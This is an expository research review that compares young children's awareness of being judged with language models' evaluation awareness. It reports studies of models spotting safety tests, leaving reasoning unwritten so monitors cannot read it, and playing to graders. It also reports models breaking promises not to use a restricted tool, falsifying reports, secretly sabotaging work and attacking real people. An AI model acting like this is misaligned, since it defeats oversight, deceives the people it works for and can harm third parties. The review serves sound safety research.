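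The more informative comparison keeps the prize the same and changes only whether the researcher will know whether the child waited. Whichever treat was on offer, three children in 30 waited when she wouldn't find out, and 12 or 13 waited when she would. She was out of the room while they decided, so they couldn't have been reading her face as Hans read his questioner's posture, and must have anticipated her reaction.

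That still falls short of reasoning about her beliefs. A child who leaves early has to admit to an adult that they gave up, and they may dread doing so without thinking about what the adult will conclude about them. In the 2020 experiments, merely mentioning the teacher might have reminded children of classroom rules. A stricter test would vary only what the adult has seen.

### Correcting an observer's impression

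Most of the children in Asaba and Gweon's (2022) study, *Young children infer and manage what others think about them*, were three or four years old and attended a nursery school at Stanford University. The experimenters used a hidden remote control to decide when each child succeeded or failed at making a toy work, so they could choose exactly what an observer saw.

In the simplest experiment, each of 70 children failed twice to make a toy go in front of one adult and then succeeded twice in front of another. The experimenter asked half of the children which adult thought they could make the toy go, and 74% chose the one who had seen them succeed. She asked the other half which adult she should tell that they could make it go, and 69% chose the one who had seen them fail. Three- and four-year-olds can evidently keep track of which adult has seen what. However, the second group may have chosen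 that adult only because the other one already knew they could do it.

Asaba and Gweon next used one observer and two toys. The observer watched the child fail twice with the first toy. The experimenter then explained how to work it, and the child succeeded. The observer left just before this success for some children and just after it for others. Every child then learned to work the second toy while the observer was away. Finally, the experimenter asked which toy the child would like to show the observer.

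All the children had a good reason to choose the second toy, because the observer had never seen what it did. They had a reason to go back to the first toy only if she had missed their success with it. Among 70 children aged three to five, 55% chose the first toy if the observer had missed their success and 28% if she had seen it. When Asaba and Gweon repeated the experiment with 100 three- and four-year-olds, the figures were 54% and 29%.

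A learned habit of doing well in front of adults can't explain this difference, since the children could show off and expect praise with either toy. Cues from the observer can't explain it either, because she was absent while they chose. But the children could have followed a simpler rule of showing people something they haven't seen. That rule also fits their roughly even split between the toys when the observer had missed both successes, since either toy would then show her something new. Asaba and Gweon acknowledge that the children needed to recognize only that the observer hadn't seen a success, not that she had a false belief about them.

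Their next experiment was harder to pass by following that rule. The observer first made both toys work herself, so she didn't need to learn anything about them. She saw the child fail with only one toy and missed the child's success with both. The experimenter offered to tell her that the child could work one of the toys, and asked the child which one to mention. In a first group of 32 children, 69% chose the toy that the observer had seen them fail with. In a second group of 50, 62% did, which on its own could easily have been chance. The combined figure was 65%.

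Asaba and Gweon also tested whether children correct any mistaken impression or mainly unflattering ones. They had 64 children draw a tree. An observer then looked at someone else's very good or very bad picture, thinking it was the child's, and the child later found out about the mistake. When the observer returned and offered a choice of drawing or playing with blocks, 42% of the children chose to draw if she had seen the bad picture, compared with 25% if she had seen the good one.

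That difference was too small to rule out chance. Many of the younger children had drawn trees that other children ranked below the bad picture, so the observer's mistake hadn't made those children look worse. After Asaba and Gweon removed the children whose drawings didn't fit the plan and a few who had no rating, the figures for the remaining 43 were 55% and 22%. They decided on this exclusion only after seeing the problem, so the new result is mainly a good reason to repeat the experiment.

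Asaba and Gweon also left out children who couldn't remember what the observer had watched. In the 100-child experiment, they excluded 32 others for this reason. The exclusion makes sense, but it means the percentages describe only children who followed what happened, not all three- and four-year-olds. When the excluded children were counted, the results of the last two experiments were weaker.

Children tracking what an observer has seen could therefore explain the firmest experimental results. The evidence that children also represent the observer's false beliefs is weaker. In the group of 50, Asaba and Gweon found no clear relationship between children's choices and their scores on standard tests of theory of mind. Still, tracking what someone has missed is a considerable step beyond the robot game. These children had never seen the toys before and didn't know the observer, so they couldn't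 have learned from experience how she would judge them. They might have learned a general rule about people who miss things, but a rule that works for any person and any event is already close to understanding what people know.

*Children selectively demonstrate their competence to a puppet when others depict it as an agent* (Asaba, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which four-year-olds failed to work a toy in front of a puppet and later succeeded. They tended to choose that toy to show the puppet if the puppet had been absent for the success. This bears on whether children are simply after a reward, since a puppet can't hand out prizes or report to a teacher. The children may have been playing along, but if so, their game included the idea that someone who had missed their success should see it.

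### From five to nine

At about five, children show concern with how others see them in more situations. Botto describes an experiment by Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello in which five-year-olds could share stickers with another child or steal them. They shared more and stole less when a third child was watching. Chimpanzees in a comparable situation didn't change their behavior. The watching child had no authority to punish anyone, but the experiment varied only whether an observer was present, so a habit of behaving well around others could by itself explain the result.

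Adults who have just met tend to think that they like the other person more than the other person likes them. Wolf, Nafe and Tomasello (2021), in *The Development of the Liking Gap*, studied 241 participants in the United States and found the same gap in children older than five. When both partners believe this, at least one of them is wrong, so a more developed model of the evaluator is evidently not always more accurate.

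Children take longer to predict how other people manage their reputations. Researchers told American children aged four to nine about two pupils, one who wanted to learn a lot and one who wanted everyone to think she was really smart. From about age six, children expected the pupil who wanted to look smart to be the one who lied about a bad test result.

Those children might just have thought that the pupil who wanted to look smart was the less honest of the two. The researchers therefore described a different situation, in which both pupils had done well and one played down her result to spare a classmate's feelings. From just over age six, children thought the pupil who wanted to look smart was less likely to have told this white lie. From just under six, they also thought she was less likely to raise her hand when the teacher offered extra help in front of the class. They were predicting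 what would make her look smart, not simply expecting her to behave badly.

Most four- and five-year-olds didn't reliably make these predictions, even though the researchers had told them what each pupil wanted. Working out the motive from behavior alone is harder still. Eight- and nine-year-olds, but not six- and seven-year-olds, suspect that a person who gives a present in public when she could have given it in private is trying to impress people.

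A three-year-old may choose the right toy to improve an adult's opinion of her several years before she can predict that another child would do something similar. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since choosing a toy is easier than following a story about two characters and comparing their motives. But a child can also benefit from managing her own reputation before she understands reputation in general, as long as she knows what this adult has seen and what he is likely to think of it.

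### Differences across cultures

The best cross-cultural evidence concerns children's understanding of false beliefs. Wellman and colleagues found that this understanding shifts with age in the same way in various countries, although their model included the child's country as a factor.

There is much less evidence about how children in different countries respond to being judged. *Waiting for the better reward* (Ding, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 Chinese and 61 British children aged three to five, using a rotating tray that brought treats within reach one after another. The experiment didn't vary who would find out what the child had done, so it can't show whether a teacher's opinion matters more to children in one country than in the other.

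The other experiments used different tasks with children from different places. Botto's toddlers lived in or around Atlanta, and about 85% of the parents in her 2020 study had college degrees. The children who waited for stickers and cookies were Chinese, and those who chose which toy to show went to a university nursery school in California. Together, these studies show what some children can do at each age, but they don't establish that children everywhere develop these abilities in the same order or at the same speed. Heyman has said she would like to find out how far the waiting results apply to other populations.

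Culture could also affect what researchers can infer from a child's choice. Asaba and Gweon expect children's concern with their reputation to depend on how much the people around them value intelligence, generosity or modesty. A child who has learned that adults dislike boasting might understand that an observer underestimates her and still decide not to show off her success. In the toy experiments, she would look like a child who hadn't noticed the observer's mistake.

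## What language models know about who is judging them

A preschooler can usually see the adult who is judging her, but a language model can't see the people and programs that judge it, and most of them never appear in its conversations. It has still read a great deal about them. As Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context*, pretraining text includes academic papers, computer code and social media posts that describe how developers train and test language models.

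### Users, raters, graders and testers

A model can face at least four kinds of evaluator, and they may want different things from the same answer.

The user is normally the only one who talks to the model. Users often state their opinions outright, and they reveal more through their wording than they intend. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models posts by real Reddit users and asked for personal details such as where the writer lived and how much they earned. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time. A model can't watch a user's face, but it can read their reaction to one answer before writing the next.

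A language model gets almost no direct information about the raters whose choices shape the reward model. The raters finish their work before the reward model scores an answer, and the language model never receives the score as input. The score is used only to adjust the network. A model therefore learns about raters partly through these adjustments and partly from text it has read. Berglund and colleagues warned that a model that had read about testing procedures and their flaws might try to make its answers compelling to the people judging them rather than correct.

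A model can learn more about an automated grader, especially in programming, where a task may come with test files the model can open. It can also guess at the parts it can't see. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, quotes the written reasoning of a version of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. On an impossible coding task, the reasoning mentioned hidden tests that might run after the model submitted its work. In another scenario, it suggested that another language model might score the answer for believability, or that a program might search the answer for keywords.

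Sometimes the prompt describes the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a random odd number, and included in the prompt what looked like a stray block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model could tell what the user wanted from what the grader rewarded, but it reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

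A safety tester may write the entire scenario, including the user, the employer and the emails in the inbox. The model can't see the tester, but it can notice flaws in the scenario. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to give their test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. A model may also recognize a well-known test because it resembles something the model has read.

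Models don't always distinguish between these evaluators. In a single passage, the o3 version in Schoen and Nitishinskaya's post referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". It also seemed to use "Redwood", an AI safety research organization, for nearly anything related to safety or testing. A model can also recognize a test but misjudge what the testers want. The post describes how a model could correctly conclude that someone was testing its alignment, then wrongly conclude that it should always follow instructions, when the testers wanted it to refuse a dangerous one.

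### Learning about a test by reading about it

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could act on a fact from its training text when the prompt didn't mention that fact. They fine-tuned two early model families, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, on descriptions of seven imaginary chatbots. One description might say that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and another that Pangolin answers in German. The descriptions included no sample conversations.

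The researchers then asked how Latent's AI would answer "What's the weather like today?" The right response was in German, although the prompt mentioned neither German nor Pangolin. The model also had to respond without first reasoning in writing.

After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the models failed even when the prompt named the chatbot. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company. Larger models did better. Ordinary pretraining is probably more like training on paraphrases, since the internet describes the same facts about AI testing in many different words.

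The facts could be about a safety test instead of Pangolin. A model that has read what the test rewards could do well on its first attempt, without having been trained with rewards to do so. Berglund and colleagues also demonstrated a toy version of this.

A model must also know that its general knowledge about testing applies to itself. Berglund and colleagues give the example of an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know how raters judge chatbots without connecting this to the answer it is writing. Berglund and colleagues thought that GPT-3, before any further training, was at best weakly aware of its situation. They expected that later training might help a model make this connection, because it rewards accurate statements about the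 model itself.

Language models and children learn about being judged in roughly opposite orders. Before it receives any reward, a pretrained model has read many stories about pupils trying to impress teachers and many accounts of people rating chatbots, but it still has to learn that it is the one being rated. A boy already knows that he is the one his father is scolding, and three-year-olds may try to correct an adult's opinion of them years before they can predict that another child will try to look smart.

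A model trained on text about flattery already associates it with certain kinds of people. This head start can help it avoid the problem in the worked example, where a learner that corrected everybody never discovered that some people prefer agreement.

### Theory-of-mind tests for models

Knowing what raters generally like is different from working out what one person believes. Researchers have measured the second ability by giving language models the same kinds of false-belief tests that psychologists give children.

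*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested models on 40 new tasks. Each consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task, so it couldn't succeed by always naming the place where the character had last seen the object. The oldest models passed none. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

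Ullman (2023) had already shown, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, that small changes to a story could undo this kind of success. In a standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave the same answer. It may have learned how such stories usually go without following what Sam could see.

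*SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) exposed a different weakness in leading models, which struggled to predict people's behavior from what those people knew. In one of its stories, the potato chips in a sealed can are moldy, and a shopper picks up the can and walks to the cashier. The models usually answered correctly that the shopper didn't know about the mold. They were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the can instead of reporting the mold, and worse still at judging whether her behavior was reasonable. To anticipate an evaluator, a model likewise has to predict what the evaluator will do from what the evaluator knows.

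These models are now several generations old, and their mistakes are poor evidence about what current models can do. But a high score from a current model is also hard to interpret. Preschoolers are unlikely to know the test already, whereas a language model's training text probably includes many versions of the story of Maxi and his chocolate. Once researchers publish a new test, it can enter the training text of later models too. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks separately from the thinking that may produce it, and considers how people and machines might arrive at similar behavior in different ways.

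How a model predicts whether a user will approve matters mainly when the situation is unfamiliar. A model that relies on remembered stories may do well with an ordinary user but go wrong with one who can see what is usually hidden, as Sam can when she sees inside the bag.

### How often models notice a test

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Researchers often score the answers with AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. According to the blog pytholic, people scored 0.921, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.830, and GPT-4o 0.795.

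A harder version of the test uses the same tasks in the real and synthetic data, because a model might otherwise just learn that tests contain more exam questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, found that Claude Opus 4.8 could tell real data from synthetic recreations 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the previous version, Opus 4.7.

A model that answers a question about testing might not have thought about testing unprompted. In a test reported in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

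The 96% is the share of cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than concluding that it was. The figure was also measured in a test, so a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% without being able to tell tests from ordinary use. The few figures from ordinary use suggest that such thoughts are rare there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight or grading in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Those samples came from other models, and the reviewers looked for a somewhat different kind of reasoning, so the contrast with 96% is only suggestive.

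Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator reviews the transcript of a simulated conversation using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, the report Anthropic published with the model, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%.

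As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't report which way those choices went or how much they changed. The 43% is compatible with a model behaving better than usual when it suspects a test, or with it doing something harmful because it thinks nobody real will suffer.

According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor reading the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a training task. The monitor can detect awareness that the model never puts into words, but, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model was trying to please the grader. Even a rate of 5% could matter, because training consists of a very large number of attempts and each one can change the model.

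A safety test can be hard to use when the model is highly aware that it is being tested. Igor Ivanov notes that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

### Whether larger models notice more

The rising figures for Claude come from models that differ in much more than size. Two studies of openly available models used a probe, a simple measurement of a network's internal activity, to try to isolate the effect of size.

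To build the probe, researchers feed a model pairs of short texts, one implying a test and the other implying ordinary use. A typical text is a question about whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, followed by "yes" or "no". The researchers average the model's internal activity for each kind of text and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction in the network's activity. They then use AUROC to measure how well that direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones in a set of 400 new prompts.

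In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The probe separated the prompts better in larger models, and the improvement followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of model size multiplied the probe's advantage over chance by the same factor. They proposed using this law to forecast evaluation awareness in future models.

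However, they left the Qwen family out of the main analysis. Its scores didn't rise with size, and they suspected that Qwen models had seen test data during training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and measured more sizes within each family. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the score rose from 0.711 for the smallest to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and partly recovered at larger sizes. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized the test prompts and found none.

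Manek's results are a good reason not to rely on the proposed law for forecasts. But they don't show that large models are less aware, because a probe finds only information stored in a particular, simple form, and a larger network could store the same information in a form the probe misses. Both studies also report only the score from the best-performing layer, which inflates the probe's score. None of the models tested is nearly as capable as the best current models.

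Manek also asked each model outright whether the prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment. The answers often bore little relation to what the probe could find inside:

| Model | Probe score (chance is 0.5) | Correct when asked (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 62% |
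| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |

The Llama model had the highest probe score of the 11 models Manek tested, yet it did no better than guessing when asked. This may be partly because it was bad at answering questions, since only 60% of its responses were usable. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the best answers despite an unremarkable probe score, and that mismatch is harder to dismiss.

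### Why a model's own account isn't enough

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so a high probe score may overstate the model's awareness. The model's written output can mislead in more ways, because it may omit information the model has detected, be wrong, or have little to do with what the model does next.

Models differ a good deal in how often they say they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each of 12 models 20 times through the same simulated job at an AI laboratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that the job might be an evaluation in 12 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, while no model from another company did so in more than 2. The Gemini models may have been better at spotting the simulation, or just more inclined to mention it. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model voiced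 no suspicion, but they caution that this is far from enough to rule out awareness.

Training can make a model write less about its evaluator without showing whether the model thinks about the evaluator any less. In one test of whether o3 would falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found reasoning about oversight or grading in 54.9% of samples from a version of the model before safety training, and in 2.7% from the released version. Misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

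Current models also have less need to write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Noticing that an email looks fake surely takes less thought than that. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the institute's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

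When a model does say it suspects an evaluation, that suspicion may not explain its behavior. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected an evaluation and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. There were too few runs to show whether suspicion affected the rate of sabotage.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be false. During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the same situation, in which the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack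 would harm real people.

Psychologists who study preschoolers have a similar problem, because a three-year-old can't reliably explain why she chose a toy. Asaba and Gweon addressed it by changing what an observer had seen and recording whether the child's choice changed. Researchers can do the same with a language model by changing what it believes about its evaluator and checking whether its behavior changes, as Højmark and colleagues did with different versions of o3.

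## Whether rewards make learners study the evaluator

Researchers could directly test whether incentives make learners model an evaluator by giving some learners a reason to study one, giving similar learners no reason, and comparing what the two groups knew afterwards. Two 2018 studies by Xiao Pan Ding, Gail Heyman and colleagues come fairly close to this test. In both, children of about three could win a game only by misleading an adult.

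### Ten days of hiding treats

The children in the first study were on average 34.7 months old, and most children don't work out how to deceive other people until about three and a half. In the game Heyman describes, a child hid a treat in one of two cups while an experimenter covered her own eyes. The experimenter then asked where the treat was, and the child indicated a cup. The experimenter won the treat if it was in that cup, and otherwise the child won it. Each child played ten rounds a day for ten days.

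Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too* reports that more than 80 children at a preschool in eastern China misled an experimenter in 12% of rounds on the first day, 50% on the second, 64% on the fourth and 84% on the tenth. Pointing at random would have misled her half the time, so the children were reliably telling the truth on the first day.

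The steady rise in the average hides some sudden changes. The researchers sorted the children into three groups by how quickly they discovered the trick:

| Group | Rounds won on the first day | Rounds won later |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35% | 100% from the second day |
| Intermediate | 0% | 67% on the fourth day, 100% by the eighth |
| Slow | 0% | 41% at the end |

Combined with the daily averages, these figures imply that about a third of the children were fast, two-fifths were intermediate and just over a quarter were slow. The 50% on the second day came from a third of the children winning every round while the rest still told the truth about three times in four, rather than from guessing.

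Nobody taught the children to deceive, so the game must have led most of them to it. *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018) reports that children with better theory of mind and executive function, the skills behind planning and self-control, tended to discover deception faster. These differences in ability partly explain why the same incentive led some children to deceive within a day and had little effect on others.

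It is less clear that the children came to understand the experimenter any better. A child could win every round by following the rule "point to the empty cup", without knowing that pointing gave the experimenter a false belief. Ten rounds a day gave the children plenty of practice to find such a rule by trial and error. A harder version of the game might test this by letting the experimenter peek on some rounds. A child who understood why pointing worked would realize that it couldn't fool an experimenter who had peeked.

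### Teaching children to deceive

The second study tested 42 children's theory of mind before and after a hiding game. The children were about 40 months old on average and showed no ability to deceive at the start. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, which both played the game against an adult on four consecutive days. The child hid a treat, such as popcorn, in one hand, and the adult had to choose the hand the child indicated. The researchers taught only one group how to win by deceiving the adult.

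The children who learned to deceive improved significantly on tests of theory of mind and executive function, while the other children did not. The researchers called this the first evidence that learning to deceive causes these skills to improve.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a finding that good liars tend to have good theory of mind. But the two groups faced the same adult and could win the same treats, so they had the same incentive and differed in what the researchers taught them. The untaught children spent four days in a game that rewarded deception, and their theory of mind didn't improve significantly. An incentive may therefore have little effect on a learner who hasn't yet found a behavior that earns the reward.

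Teaching a child to fool someone may also involve pointing out what that person doesn't know, which is a lesson in theory of mind. The improvement might have come from that lesson rather than from the practice or the prizes. Such lessons can affect deception, since *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) found that three-year-olds began to deceive after learning about mental states. With only about 20 children in each group, the deception-training study can't separate these explanations.

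### When the adult is an opponent

In both studies, children competed against an adult for a treat. The adult's opinion of them had no effect on who won, so they had no reason to find out what she liked. A child who wants approval also has to consider that lying to win a treat may make an adult think less of them.

Some children seem to worry about this even in a game. Chadmen Tan, Ding and Heyman expected that telling children in Singapore they were allowed to deceive would make them deceive more. *The Permission Paradox* (2026) reports that it made them deceive less, in three studies with a total of 279 children aged three to six. Tan, Ding and Heyman infer that children still see deception as a moral matter when the rules of a game permit it. If so, some of the children who told the truth on the first day of the ten-day study may have been trying to be good, rather than just failing to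 think of lying.

PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* suggests that children who tell the truth after getting permission to deceive may still be trying to fool their opponent. A child who hears that deception is allowed may expect her opponent to be on guard against it, so telling the truth would fool the opponent better than lying. This would require a more detailed model of the opponent than the original game did.

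Competition may also be a poor way to test what children can do with other people's beliefs. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) had four-year-olds plant a false belief in someone's mind, either to win stickers alone or to win them jointly with another player. The children did better when they were cooperating. Games against an adult could therefore underestimate what children learn about the adults they want to please, although the partner in the sticker game wasn't evaluating the children either.

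### Reasoning about evaluation during training

Reinforcement learning gives a language model far more practice than any preschooler gets, and researchers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late checkpoint from a training run in OpenAI's o3 family. The run used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The share of test runs in which the model's written reasoning discussed being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. In one test, the late checkpoint searched for files with names like "grader".

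Nobody had told the model to think about evaluation. But as with the children, this evidence compares one learner before and after practice. It doesn't show whether reasoning about the grader helped the model score well or just tended to appear alongside something else that did.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the second possibility in a simulation. The researchers rewarded a simple learner only for the hidden quality of its actions. Some actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward but was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Remarks about evaluators could spread the same way if they tended to appear in longer and more careful reasoning.

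The simulation illustrates the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. For a trait that each output either has or lacks, the push from selection is roughly proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where *p* is the share of outputs that have the trait. If *p* is zero, nothing happens, however well the trait would have paid. At 2% the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.02, and at 20% it is 0.16, so the same advantage in reward makes the trait spread about eight times as fast. A rare habit can therefore remain rare for much of a training run and then become common quickly.

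A model's written reasoning is an incomplete measure of its attention to the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two checkpoints from the o3 family in situations designed to reveal this attention. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts a checkpoint acted to suit the grader without mentioning it.

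### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking means basing behavior on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whatever the motive. Højmark and colleagues measured it by changing those beliefs and observing the effect on behavior.

The obvious way to change a model's belief is to put a statement in the prompt. This sometimes works, as with the stray metadata about even numbers, but a capable model may suspect a trick. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user's wishes and the grader's as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. This could be loyalty to the user or an attempt to please whoever was running the test.

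Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on invented research papers, news articles and textbooks that presented a claim about the grader as true. The model learns the claim much as GPT-3 learned that Pangolin speaks German, so the test prompt never has to mention the claim.

Suppose the documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users like them too, or it may write more of them just because the documents mentioned them so often.

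To deal with these alternatives, the documents also describe a rival authority with the opposite preference. The rival might be the user or OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European Union regulation serves as a control. The researchers then train a second copy of the model on documents in which the grader and the rival have swapped preferences. For a feature *f*, such as list comprehensions, they calculate

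grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the rival doesn't) − (rate of *f* when the rival wants *f* and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy writes list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points. The gap would be 100 points for a model that always obeyed the grader and −100 points for one that always obeyed the rival. If the documents only made list comprehensions more familiar, both copies would write more of them and the increase would cancel out.

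Højmark and colleagues first tested three coding style choices unrelated to safety: list comprehensions or ordinary loops, single or double quotation marks, and how cautiously the code handles errors. They measured the gap at several checkpoints of the o3 run on 14 coding evaluations, using about 1,800 answers for each evaluation's figure. On average, the gap in the grader's favor rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

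This comparison rules out the explanation that training simply made the model more obedient to any authority it had read about. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints learned more from the documents. A model with no preference between pleasing users and pleasing OpenAI's leadership would show no gap between them, however well it knew what each wanted. But a small, constant preference for the grader would become more visible as the model learned more about what the grader liked.

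### When the grader rewards a broken promise

Quotation marks are a low-stakes way to please a grader. In a second set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the other way round. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that it couldn't complete without a restricted tool, and had it promise a supervisor not to use that tool. They counted how often it broke the promise:

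| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its apparent good behavior was therefore still in line with what the grader rewarded.

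The 87% is also close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behavior, as one would expect if it had already been acting on that assumption. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about promises and honesty made the model more honest in general, whatever it believed about the grader.

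### Checking the measurement

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to models whose training gave them a better idea of the answer. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap favored the authority each copy was trained to flatter, although it was smaller for the copy trained to flatter the user.

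They then measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, that is, to get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. Kimi K2.5's gap changed far less, and Redwood had separately judged that its tendency to hack was weaker.

A model can reward-hack without being a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, out of a narrow habit, without considering the grader. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only habits like that, its preference for list comprehensions shouldn't have become so much more responsive to what it believed the grader liked. Because researchers changed the rewards and compared the resulting model with the original, this is better evidence than the children's games that rewards can make a learner attend to its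 evaluator. But the training deliberately rewarded cheating, so ordinary training may have a weaker effect or none.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether a training environment could be exploited for reward, and that this sometimes affected its behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with being graded, the model mainly showed less of certain habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and its behavior did not become strikingly worse.

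The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect didn't replicate. This is a good reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes more focused on its grader, though one person's project for a training course doesn't cast strong doubt on the o3 findings themselves.

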